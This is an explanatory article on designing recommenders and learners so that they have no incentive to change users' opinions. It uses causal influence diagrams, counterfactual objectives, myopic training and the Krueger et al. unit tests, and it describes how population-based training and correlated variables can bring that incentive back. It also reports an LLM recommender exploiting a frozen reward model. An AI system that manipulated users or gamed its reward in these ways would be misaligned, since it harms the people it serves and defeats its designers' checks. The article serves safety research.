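# Hiding incentives with an inaccurate causal model: systems designed to treat their influence on users as absent

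## What it means to hide an incentive from a learning system

A news recommender is a program that chooses which articles to show a reader. The company that runs it usually judges it by clicks. The program can get more clicks by working out what a reader already likes and offering more of it. It can also get more by changing what the reader likes, for example by showing someone angry political stories until they open little else, which makes their next click easy to predict. Both methods increase clicks, so clicks alone give the program no reason to match a reader's tastes rather than change them.

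Hiding a recommender's incentive to change readers means building it to learn or plan as if its articles had no influence on them. The articles still affect people, but the program no longer chooses them for that effect. Researchers have proposed such designs for recommenders, forecasters, machines with a stop button and language models. In each design, some component treats a real influence as absent.

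Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the underlying phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which changes who reads. Exposure to a fake story can make the story seem more accurate, which changes what a given reader will click on next. Such shifts need not be bad. For example, a working collision alarm makes its own predictions wrong by making crashes rarer.

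### Causal models and causal influence diagrams

A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with three variables: the posts a recommender shows, the user's opinion, and the user's clicks. Posts influence opinion, and posts and opinion both influence clicks. In a graph, each influence is an arrow. The full model adds a function for every variable, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random term for everything the model leaves out.

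Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that the reader is calm today, that measured articles leave the reader calm, and that inflammatory articles make the reader agitated. Weekly clicks then depend on the articles and on the reader's state:

| | Measured articles | Inflammatory articles |
|---|---|---|
| Calm reader | 5 | 3 |
| Agitated reader | 6 | 9 |

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. For example, do(posts = inflammatory) replaces whatever normally determines the posts with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Under this intervention, the reader becomes agitated and clicks nine times. This differs from observing that people who see inflammatory posts click a lot, because the recommender might pick such posts for people who already clicked a lot, and the intervention removes that influence of past clicks on the posts.

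We can also use the model to calculate how many times this reader would click on inflammatory articles if they held the opinion that measured articles would have given them, which is three. No reader is ever in that situation, but the model gives a definite value for it, and much of what follows depends on such values.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for the agent's decision and its score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw decisions as rectangles and scores ("utility nodes") as octagons. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it chooses. A decision node has no function determining its value until someone supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing. For the recommender, the reader's original opinions affect the system's estimate of those opinions, and the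 estimate informs the choice of posts. The posts then influence the reader's opinions, and these influenced opinions affect the clicks. Posts also affect clicks directly, because some headlines attract readers whatever their opinions.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when changing that variable is a means of raising its score. Everitt and colleagues define this through a comparison. Take an optimal policy π\*, one that no other policy beats on expected score. Let U be the total score, X the variable in question, and X_d the value that X would take if the agent had made some decision d instead. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given the information *pa* available to the agent, if for every optimal policy

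$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

The left side is the expected score when X behaves as if the decision had been d while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. In the table, the optimal policy is to show inflammatory articles, which earn nine clicks against five for measured ones. If only the reader's opinion responds as if the articles had been measured, the reader stays calm and the inflammatory articles earn three clicks. The score changes from nine to three, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a simpler version of the test in an online post. The agent is given two copies of its decision, one that acts only through the variable and one that acts in all other ways. The incentive is present if the copy that acts through the variable makes any difference to the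 score.

The arrows alone can rule out the incentive, whatever the functions are. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. If such a path exists, some choice of functions produces the incentive, though the actual functions may not. The reader's influenced opinions lie on such a path. Their original opinions do not, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, even though a recommender would benefit from being able to set them.

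The test gives a yes or no answer and does not measure how strong an incentive is, and the answer is reliable only if the arrows in the diagram are right. It also covers just one decision by one agent. In actor-critic systems, a common design, one component picks actions and another scores them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that the component that picks actions can behave as if it had an incentive to control its surroundings even where the single-agent test finds none. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn about proxies in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A recommender with no incentive on opinion may still choose the articles it would choose if it had one, because it has an incentive on a variable that moves in step with opinion.

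### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* when the behaviour would improve performance and *absent* when it would not. For example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers is present if some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, and absent if all readers are equally predictable. Whether a particular learner will ever find an incentive is a separate question.

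An incentive that is present is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to act on it more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. For example, if a recommender learns only from the click on the article it has just shown, nothing in its training connects today's article with who visits tomorrow, so the incentive to drive readers away can stay hidden. An outer training process that compares several recommenders over a longer period is affected by who visits, so it may reveal the incentive even though the performance measure is unchanged.

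A learner *pursues* an incentive if it behaves in the rewarded way, and *eschews* it otherwise. A recommender might have a revealed incentive to drive readers away but eschew it, because learning which articles repel which people is too hard, or because changing the interests of the people who stay earns more reward.

When an audit finds no manipulation, the incentive may be hidden, or it may be revealed but the learner is still too weak to exploit it. If the incentive is revealed, a bigger model or a longer training run could suddenly lead to manipulation. By definition, neither change would reveal a hidden incentive, so a designer who expects the system to improve needs the incentive to be hidden, not just unpursued. An incentive can also be hidden by accident. Many learning algorithms ignore the effects of their own outputs for convenience, and a team that does not know this can reveal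 the incentive with a change that looks harmless.

### Four places for the no-influence assumption

According to Carey and colleagues, the recommender's incentive depends on posts influencing opinion and on opinion influencing the score. They see little that a designer can do about the influence of posts on opinion. But a designer can cut the link from opinion to the score, or have the system plan or learn as if posts had no influence on opinion. The no-influence assumption, that the system's outputs do not change its users, can therefore be built in at any of four places.

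The inaccuracy can be in the objective. The designer scores the recommender on the clicks that readers would have made with their original opinions, for instance by predicting those clicks with a frozen model of the user. The system's model of the world may be entirely accurate, including how articles change people, while its score is based on hypothetical clicks instead of real ones.

The inaccuracy can be in the planning model, the causal model the agent uses to evaluate its actions. The designer leaves the score unchanged but deletes the arrow from posts to opinions before the system compares its options. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes an agent of this kind as "imagining that it cannot influence" the protected variable when it chooses. "Imagining" is a good word because the same program could keep a second, accurate model, learned from data, for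 other purposes.

The assumption that a system has no influence on users can also come from its training procedure or data, in which case no part of the system has to represent influence. Machine learning commonly assumes that training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which rules out outputs that alter later inputs. Krueger and colleagues give content recommendation as a case where practitioners make this assumption even though it is false. Designers can also make the assumption roughly true during training. For example, Carey and colleagues suggest training the click predictor on data in which each user sees only one post, so that no click reflects the effect of earlier posts. These data accurately describe the users who produced them, and mislead only when applied to a service where each user sees hundreds of posts.

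The last place the inaccuracy could lie is in the system's own beliefs. Carey evaluates an instrumental control incentive in a model of the real environment but evaluates intent in a model of what the agent believes. On these definitions, a recommender that falsely believed its articles changed nobody could not intend to change opinions, even though the incentive to do so would still exist in the real environment. This is the only case that clearly involves a false belief in the strict sense. It presupposes a system that has beliefs, which is doubtful for a click predictor and more natural to say of a language model. Carey and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues do not present their methods as deceiving the system, and neither does *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022).

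### The same choice from a true model and a false one

Changing the objective and changing the planning model can lead to the same action. One recommender might have a true model and a counterfactual objective, which counts the clicks the reader would have given if still calm. Its model predicts that inflammatory articles will agitate the reader, but its score uses only the top row of the table, where measured articles earn five and inflammatory ones three. Another recommender might have the ordinary objective and a false model in which readers always stay calm, so it computes the same two scores. Both show measured articles, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a general form of this equivalence.

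The two recommenders respond differently to evidence. Suppose each one shows inflammatory articles for a week, through an error or a deliberate experiment, and logs nine clicks. The true model predicted nine, so it needs no correction. Inflammatory articles still score three, because the objective never depended on what an agitated reader does. The false model predicted three. If that recommender fits its model to its data, it can remove this large error by restoring the missing arrow from posts to opinions. Inflammatory articles are then worth nine, and the recommender switches to them. Its designer could forbid the update, but its predictions would stay wrong.

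The counterfactual objective is still not safe by default, because someone has to estimate what the calm reader would have clicked on. If that estimate comes from people whom earlier articles have already changed, the score will again include the articles' influence.

### Why designers hide the incentive at all

A more direct way to stop manipulation would be to lower the system's score whenever it changes a reader for the worse. That requires deciding which changes are bad, and Farquhar and colleagues call specifying desirable preferences an "unenviable task". There may be no well-defined ethical ranking of, say, political views. Even if one existed, it might be wrong to write it into software, and people may not trust a system's designers to describe it.

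Asking people to rate the system's behaviour does not solve the problem because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, the system can earn better ratings by altering the raters' preferences until they are easier to satisfy. Hiding the incentive avoids the need for a ranking. It also deals with a whole class of strategies at once, because the designer names the variable that the system should have no reason to influence and does not have to foresee each way of influencing it. The designer still has to make some value judgements. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protect users' preferences but decide that the system may fairly build up users' loyalty to the platform by giving good service.

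Removing an incentive to change people is also different from giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Suppose a reader believes that a local factory is safe, and a carefully investigated article shows that it is not. A recommender rewarded for keeping opinions constant would have reason to withhold the article or follow it with reassuring ones. A recommender with no incentive either way would show the article if it predicted a click. Krueger and colleagues often prefer having no incentive because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change minds.

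*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later proposal, also treats preference change as natural but would limit its size and speed. It compares how a person's preferences change under the system with how they would change under a baseline policy, and it sets a maximum for each step and for the total. Enforcing these limits requires estimating the system's influence on people, which a no-influence assumption leaves out.

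An indifferent system can still change people, even though it gains nothing from doing so. Carey gives the example of persuasive videos that a user would have clicked on even before any change in preferences. A recommender scored on the user's original tastes would still show those videos, and they would still change the user's preferences.

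## A recommender scored on the user's original opinions

The most direct of these designs changes the recommender's objective and leaves its model of the world unchanged. Carey and colleagues begin with a program that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks over some period. Their concern comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that such a program "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Their redesign scores the program on the number of clicks a separate model predicts from the opinions the user held before the recommender showed them anything, instead of on the user's real clicks.

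The designers could build a model of the user's original opinions and freeze it. A click predictor takes this frozen model and a candidate post and returns the probability of a click. The recommender then chooses the posts with the highest total predicted clicks. The user reads them, clicks on some and may change their mind, but none of this affects the score.

### Which path disappears and which remains

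In the ordinary recommender, posts affect the score both directly and through the reader's opinions. The redesign removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the score. Posts still change opinions, but no path leads from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

The direct path from posts to predicted clicks remains. Everitt and colleagues point out that the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, and so delivers content the user wants. Without that incentive, it would have no reason to choose one post over another.

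The frozen model of the user's opinions also has an arrow into the score. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the instrumental control incentive from *value of control*, which a variable has if the agent could score higher by setting it at will. The frozen model can have value of control, because a recommender that could rewrite it would replace the user's profile with that of someone who clicks on everything. The recommender cannot do this, because no arrow runs from the posts to the frozen model. The design works only while that arrow is absent, and routine maintenance can easily add it.

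### Two ways to build the click predictor

The predictor has to estimate what the original user would click on. Ordinary click logs do not contain that information, because a user who clicked on the fiftieth post had already seen forty-nine others. Carey and colleagues suggest either using a prediction model that assumes independence between posts or training the predictor on data in which each user sees only one post.

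The independence assumption can be written as an equation. Let *o* be the user's original opinions, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on the posts in order, and *c*ₖ the click on post number *k*. The assumption is that

$$P(c_k \mid p_1, \dots, p_k, o) = P(c_k \mid p_k, o).$$

On the left, the chance of a click depends on everything the user has seen so far, while on the right it depends only on the current post and the user's original opinions. If we read this as a claim about causes, it means earlier posts make no difference to how a user responds to later ones. This is the no-influence assumption for a sequence of posts, and it is false wherever reading something can change what a person wants to read next.

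Experimental evidence also counts against the equation's independence assumption. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) had people rate songs alongside "like" and "dislike" cues from three recommendation systems, which were 80%, 50% and 20% accurate. The cues shifted people's preferences, especially when people trusted the system. Trust depended on how accurate the system had been, and people were sensitive to this within the first ten trials. The effect of one recommendation therefore depended on the recommendations before it, which the equation rules out. The experiment is weak evidence of how far a news feed moves political opinions, but it does show that independence is a poor default.

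Researchers who want to study influence often build it into their models from the start. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a user who clicks on a recommendation moves towards it. The user's next opinion is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$x_{\text{next}} = (\zeta - \beta)\,x_0 + \beta\,s + (1 - \zeta)\,u.$$

Here *x*₀ is the user's initial opinion, *s* is the influence of other people, *u* is the position of the recommended content, and β and ζ set the weights. For a user who does not click, the last term is zero. This is a modelling assumption, not a finding, but it shows that independence would require at least that the weight on *u* be zero for everyone.

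Training on one post per user avoids the false assumption, because no earlier post can then have influenced a click. Everitt and colleagues describe the same idea as predicting how many clicks each post would receive "if it was offered individually".

This method discards a great deal of data. Suppose a service has a million users who each see 200 posts a year. It logs 200 million responses, and under the one-post rule the designers can keep one million of them, or 0.5%. A service that is already running is worse off, because all its current users have seen many posts. Only new users can supply suitable data, and each supplies a single click or non-click.

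A user's response to one post also reveals very little about their original opinions, which the design assumes the recommender can model fairly accurately. Designers would have to pool data across users, for instance by sorting people into interest groups using information from elsewhere, and then predict each person's opinions from their group. The recommendations would fit each person less well than those of a system that learns from a long history, but a long history mixes a user's original tastes with the tastes that the system has given them.

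A weak predictor does more damage here than in a system that only uses it to rank posts, because training steers the recommender towards whatever the predictor scores highly. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), researchers trained a language-model recommender to maximise the scores of a frozen model of users' tastes, using two product datasets, Beauty and Sports. The trained recommender concentrated its top recommendations on far fewer products.

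The frozen model still contained information specific to individual users. When it ranked the products itself, it put 3,407 different products first for at least one user on Beauty, and 1,356 on Sports. Its top ten included the right product for about 7.0% of test users on Beauty and 3.8% on Sports, compared with 1.3% and 1.9% when everyone received the same ranking. Training on random scores or on a simple rule did not produce the same collapse, so the problem came from optimising against the frozen model.

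The researchers did not build that model to exclude influence on users, so their result does not test the redesign by Carey and colleagues. It is still relevant to the path that the redesign leaves in place. A recommender can raise its predicted score without changing anyone's opinions, by finding items that score well for almost everybody, and it can still serve people badly.

### Cats and pandas

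An example from an online discussion of the design shows how it changes a recommender's choices. The recommender picks five posts in advance and shows them one after another. The user leaves at the first post they don't click on. They click on a post about cats 50% of the time. They click on the first panda post only 40% of the time, but if they do, they come to like pandas and click on every later panda post.

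The user makes a second click only after a first, and a third only after a second. If *q*₁ to *q*₅ are the chances of clicking on each post once the user has reached it, the expected number of clicks is

$$q_1 + q_1 q_2 + q_1 q_2 q_3 + \dots + q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5.$$

For five cat posts, the total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97. For five panda posts, a user who clicks on the first panda clicks on all the rest, so every term is 0.4 and the total is 2.0. A recommender that ignores the change in taste uses 40% for every panda, so its terms are 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, which add up to about 0.66.

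| Five posts | Chance of a click on each | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% every time | 0.97 |
| Pandas, with influence counted | 40%, then 100% | 2.0 |
| Pandas, with influence ignored | 40% every time | 0.66 |

An ordinary click-maximiser compares 2.0 for pandas with 0.97 for cats and shows pandas. The redesigned recommender does not count clicks that come from a new fondness for pandas, so it compares 0.66 with 0.97 and shows cats.

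The figure of 0.66 is a correct estimate of how often a person would click if they never warmed to pandas, but it is too low by a factor of three as a forecast of what will happen if the system shows five pandas. The design by Carey and colleagues needs only the estimate for a person whose opinion stays the same, so the design's inaccuracy is in its objective.

In this example, the design also loses the company about half the clicks it could have had. The user may lose something too, since learning to enjoy pandas is harmless and perhaps pleasant. The design treats this change the same way as a drift into political rage, because it leaves out all gains that come from changed opinions. A designer who wants to allow some kinds of influence has to decide which ones, and the design was appealing largely because it made that decision unnecessary.

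The recommender can still influence people, as a small change to the numbers shows. Suppose users click on a first panda 60% of the time. Even with influence ignored, the predicted total for five pandas is now about 1.38 clicks, more than for the cats. The recommender shows pandas because they suit the user's original tastes, and the user still becomes a panda enthusiast. Similarly, if every available post would change the user's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever post it picks. The harm this does depends on the stability of people's preferences, meaning how well they withstand influence that nobody is aiming at them.

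### When a correlated variable brings the manipulation back

Critics of the design have argued that influence can return in a more systematic form. In their example, the publisher of a mobile game wants new players to buy expensive items, and its program chooses each new player's first opponent. If the program picks a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, the new player loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys one. The program has made money by changing how the player ranks the weapons.

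The redesign scores the program on the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons. Suppose that a longsword and a showy, expensive sword are equally good, and that the player knows this before the first match. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful. Losing to the expensive one also raises the player's opinion of expensive swords, but the score uses the player's original opinion. The program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever sword the opponent uses, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the expensive one.

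The critics then replace the expensive sword with an expensive mace. The mace is as good as the longsword, but a player has to use it differently. A new player who loses to a mace comes to rank maces more highly and also begins to learn how to fight with one. In the program's data, the ranking and the skill always change together. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the possible cases are:

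| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | Sword | $5 |
| Mace | Prefers maces | Mace | $20 |
| Mace | Original | Mace | Never observed |

The redesigned score requires the last row, so the program has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but without coming to prefer maces. No player in its data is in that situation, and two rules fit the observed purchases equally well. The first is that players buy the weapon they rank highest. It gives $5 for the missing row, so the program has no reason to choose the mace. The second is that players buy the weapon they know how to use. It gives $20, so the program matches every new player with an opponent carrying a mace. Holding the ranking at its original value doesn't change this, because the second rule doesn't use the ranking.

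A program that learned the second rule would have no instrumental control incentive on the player's ranking in the redesigned diagram. It would still move each player's ranking in the same direction, just as a manipulative program would. More data may not help much, because any players who learn the mace without changing their ranking are likely to be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are and buys whichever looks best. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist bought.

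Inflammatory articles about a political feud make readers angry and also teach them who is involved. A news recommender might be scored using the reader's original mood but their current knowledge. If knowledge of the feud predicts clicks as well as anger does, the recommender will keep showing these articles, and readers will keep getting angrier.

The designers accepted that a system can influence a variable even without an incentive to do so, especially where the variable and the score are statistically dependent. Everitt and colleagues changed Carey and colleagues' term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". They state that the concept excludes side effects, even when every optimal policy changes the variable in the same way. Carey later added a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not the agent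 gains from it.

The critics replied that "side effect" understates the problem, because the agent can learn to behave as if manipulating the variable on purpose. They have a point about the player, who ends up with the same false belief about maces either way. The distinction still helps a designer decide what to fix. If the program were rewarded for changing the ranking, the designer would have to change the score. Here the score already leaves out the ranking, so the designer has to deal with the skill instead.

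According to another reply in the same discussion, the designer can do that by drawing the player's skill as a separate variable, drawing its connection with the ranking, and holding both at their original values when computing the score. According to the reply, the critics' diagram also leaves out other ways an opponent affects purchases. For example, an opponent might win and steal everything the player owns, forcing the player to buy replacements. The designer could hold that effect constant too.

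Each variable held constant removes some of the manipulation and some of the program's ability to make money. Once enough variables are held constant, the choice of opponent no longer affects the score, and the publisher might as well pick opponents at random. Random selection may be fine for matching players, but it is a poor way to recommend news because a random feed is of little use to anybody.

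The publisher could also break the correlation on purpose, perhaps by offering some new players a lesson in using the mace before they have lost to one. This would supply data close to the missing row for ordinary players, provided that the lesson did not itself make them prefer maces. For a news feed, the one-post method already does something similar. Someone who has seen no earlier posts still has their original mood and knowledge, so the predictor holds both constant without the designer having to list them. This protects against the influence of earlier posts on later clicks, but not against a headline that makes readers angry enough to click on its own article, because the one-post data includes that effect too.

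### When the user model comes from users already influenced

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise a problem about where the user model comes from. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider. Most trained recommenders are fixed once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues include the training process when judging whether a system would adapt.

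This definition gives a test for whether a recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. Suppose people reacted differently to the posts they see, and the designers rebuilt the recommender in the same way. If the new recommender would choose different posts because of that change, the system's influence is goal-directed. To represent the test, Kenton and colleagues add a second node to the diagram for each variable. This node stands for the variable's *mechanism*, the rule that determines how it depends on other variables. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which rules would change if another rule changed.

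They apply the test to the diagram in which Everitt and colleagues found no incentive on opinion. If the designers fitted the click predictor to past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to posts would change those data, then the predictor, and then the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram does not show this chain, because it looks the same whether the predictor came from past users or from a more careful procedure.

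Suppose the service has shown sequences of five pandas to 100 past users. Sixty left after the first panda without clicking, and forty clicked on all five. The service has therefore shown 260 panda posts and received 200 clicks, a rate of about 77%. A predictor that learns from these logs and assumes independence between posts will give every panda a 77% chance of a click, and every cat 50%. It predicts about 2.44 clicks in total for five pandas, higher than the true figure of 2.0. The recommender therefore shows pandas, although its score has no term for the user's influenced opinions.

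If seeing pandas did not make users like them more, users would click on each panda 40% of the time however many they had seen. The click rate in the logs would then be 40%, and the recommender would switch to cats. Its choice therefore depends on whether its posts change users, and the test is meant to detect this dependence. A predictor trained on one post per user predicts a 40% click rate for pandas whether or not users come to like them more, so the recommender shows cats either way.

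These numbers also show a weakness in the first of the two methods that Carey and colleagues suggest. Assuming independence spreads the influence evenly over all the panda posts, including the first one, rather than removing it from the data. The assumption gives the intended score only if the click rates come from people whom the system has not yet influenced, and anyone with such data has already done most of what the second method requires.

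Kenton and colleagues do not claim that the redesign must fail. Both earlier papers state that the predictions must leave out the effect of changed opinions, and Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a procedure that Farquhar and colleagues later described in more detail. Everitt and Farquhar also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*. Its objection is that a designer cannot tell from the diagram alone which of the two systems they have built. The paper concludes that one can trust this kind of graphical analysis only when no mechanism other than an agent's own decision rule depends on another mechanism. Someone auditing such a recommender therefore has to ask where the click predictor's training data came from, as well as what the recommender is scored on.

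The same difficulty returns whenever the designers update the user model. A frozen model goes out of date because users change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Someone who joined the service as a student may since have had children, changed jobs and lost interest in half of what they used to read. If the designers never update the model, the recommender keeps choosing posts to suit the opinions that person held as a student. If they refit it every month to the user's recent clicks, this month's posts affect next month's model, which adds the missing arrow from posts to the model of the user's opinions. A recommender trained to maximise its score over several months would then score higher by making the user easier to please. Even a recommender trained to maximise only the current month's score would use a profile influenced by its earlier posts.

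Refitting the predictor only on new users' first clicks would avoid this. It could then keep up with news events and changing fashions without learning from people whom the service had influenced. But it would learn nothing about how existing users had changed.

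## Short-sighted learners whose training process finds the hidden incentive

A designer can also keep real clicks as the score and limit what the recommender learns from them. If nothing in its training connects today's article with later clicks, the incentive to change readers can stay hidden.

### How training leaves out later effects

Much machine learning already works this way. In supervised learning, a click predictor learns from logged examples, each recording a user, an article and whether the user clicked. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce its error on each example. If an article also changes what the user clicks on next week, that effect appears in a different example. The method treats the two examples as independent, so it gives today's recommendation no credit for making next week's click easier to predict.

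Reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards for its actions, normally does give this credit. A standard agent learns to maximise

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the present reward is left, and researchers call the learner *myopic*. In the example of the cats and pandas, the user leaves at the first post they don't click on, and anyone who clicks on the first panda clicks on all the rest. A recommender with γ = 1 therefore compares 2.0 expected clicks for five pandas with 0.97 for five cats, and shows pandas. A myopic one compares a 40% chance of a click on the first panda with a 50% chance on the first cat, and shows the cat.

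Setting γ to zero gives later effects no value and, unlike the independence assumption, doesn't rely on a false model of users. With both approaches, articles still affect later clicks, so the protection depends on every part of the training process being short-sighted, including any part that compares finished recommenders and keeps the best.

### Two tests in which a sacrifice now pays off later

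Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments to check whether a training method keeps such an incentive hidden. They call these unit tests, after the short checks programmers run on pieces of code. In both, the learner can improve its later results by accepting a worse result now, and it passes if it does not learn to do so. The environments are simple enough that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it, so a pass is unlikely to mean that the learner was too weak. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had raised the same problem in an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

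In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers every round. Both vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. In symbols, the numbers are

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

and the hidden state *s* is 0 after a second guess above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

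Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 per round. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. Its total error is lower, although its second guess is worse than it needs to be in every round. A recommender does something similar if it shows a less suitable article today to make the reader more predictable tomorrow.

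The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own move from the previous round:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in the current round, whatever happened in the last one, while cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. Constant defection therefore earns −1/2 a round, constant cooperation earns 0, and alternating averages −1/4. A myopic learner should defect every time. The designers want defection, which reverses the game's usual moral, and cooperation stands for investing in a change to the environment. The learner does not observe its previous move, and its whole policy is one number that sets how likely it is to defect.

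Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time.

### What happens when training also selects among learners

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning algorithms that trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it scores all the learners and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to their settings, in this case the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the learner. They kept the same tests, loss function and discount factor as before.

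With large populations, the learners often failed, raising their second guess above 0.5 in the prediction test and cooperating in the game. More frequent selection and larger populations both made failure more common. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates a lot, and selection then copies it.

Selection over a longer period than each learner's training can explain at most part of the failure, because learners also failed when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward. In the game, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it probably gets 0, whereas a learner that defects now probably defected before and gets −1/2. Selection on a single reward therefore favours cooperators, even though each act of cooperation lowers the reward in its own round.

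An example adapted from one by Krueger and colleagues shows why defectors do not take over. Five learners are cooperating and earning 0 each when one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, the best score, so selection replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because its own last move was defection. The copy earns 1/2 because the last move in its environment was cooperation. Selection then copies the second defector's policy over the original's, which changes nothing because the two policies are the same. One round later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so selection starts turning defectors back into cooperators. If no other learner switches, all five end up cooperating again.

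To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised the total reward over the whole interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer period was responsible. Under either training method, someone who inspected only the loss function or the discount factor would have missed the problem, because both were unchanged.

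### How Q-learning can fail without any outer loop

To test the effect of correlation alone, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no selection among learners. In this setting, Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. It takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher average.

If the learner's current move were unrelated to its previous one, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. When it averages the rewards for each action, it attributes to the current action a reward that the previous action partly caused.

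The learner failed in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, and in ten of thirty runs in a larger set. In the failed runs, its average rewards for cooperating and defecting stayed close together, at around −0.07. When a learner that has been cooperating tries defecting, it earns 1/2, which raises the average for defection. If that average rises above the one for cooperation, the learner starts defecting repeatedly and earns −1/2 a round, which lowers the average until cooperation looks better again. The pattern still appeared in runs of 50,000 rounds.

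These failures happened only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner a made-up memory of defecting after a defection and set the first round as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice. The failures under population-based training are stronger evidence because they did not need a specially chosen start.

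### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It runs several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to another copy after every round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation no longer improves a learner's score relative to its rivals, so selection is less likely to favour it. If there are more learners than rounds between selection steps, no learner returns to the same copy before selection takes place.

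In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. In a population that small, the next learner may often be a copy of the one that cooperated, so the benefit would stay with the same policy. That might explain some of the remaining cooperation, though the experiments did not test it.

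The method is hard to apply in a real service. If a company compares its recommenders on 90 days of data and swaps them daily, it needs more than 90 recommenders so that none returns to the same group of users within that period. The groups must also not influence each other, which is hard to ensure when users share articles with friends.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The user's type becomes more or less loyal to the service depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic always rises. The experiment used twenty recommenders, each a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In half of the runs, population-based training copied the most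 accurate networks over the least accurate ones every ten rounds. Because users change under any recommender, the experiment measured whether this selection increased the change.

Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Greater accuracy might itself cause more change, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, selection was associated with more change only above 60% accuracy, and with less change at low accuracy.

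They concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed. If that is right, a company that tested an early, inaccurate version would have found selection reassuring. The pattern held across settings only when all types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The simulation is evidence that the effect can occur in something like a news feed, but it is too crude to predict how large the effect would be in a real one.

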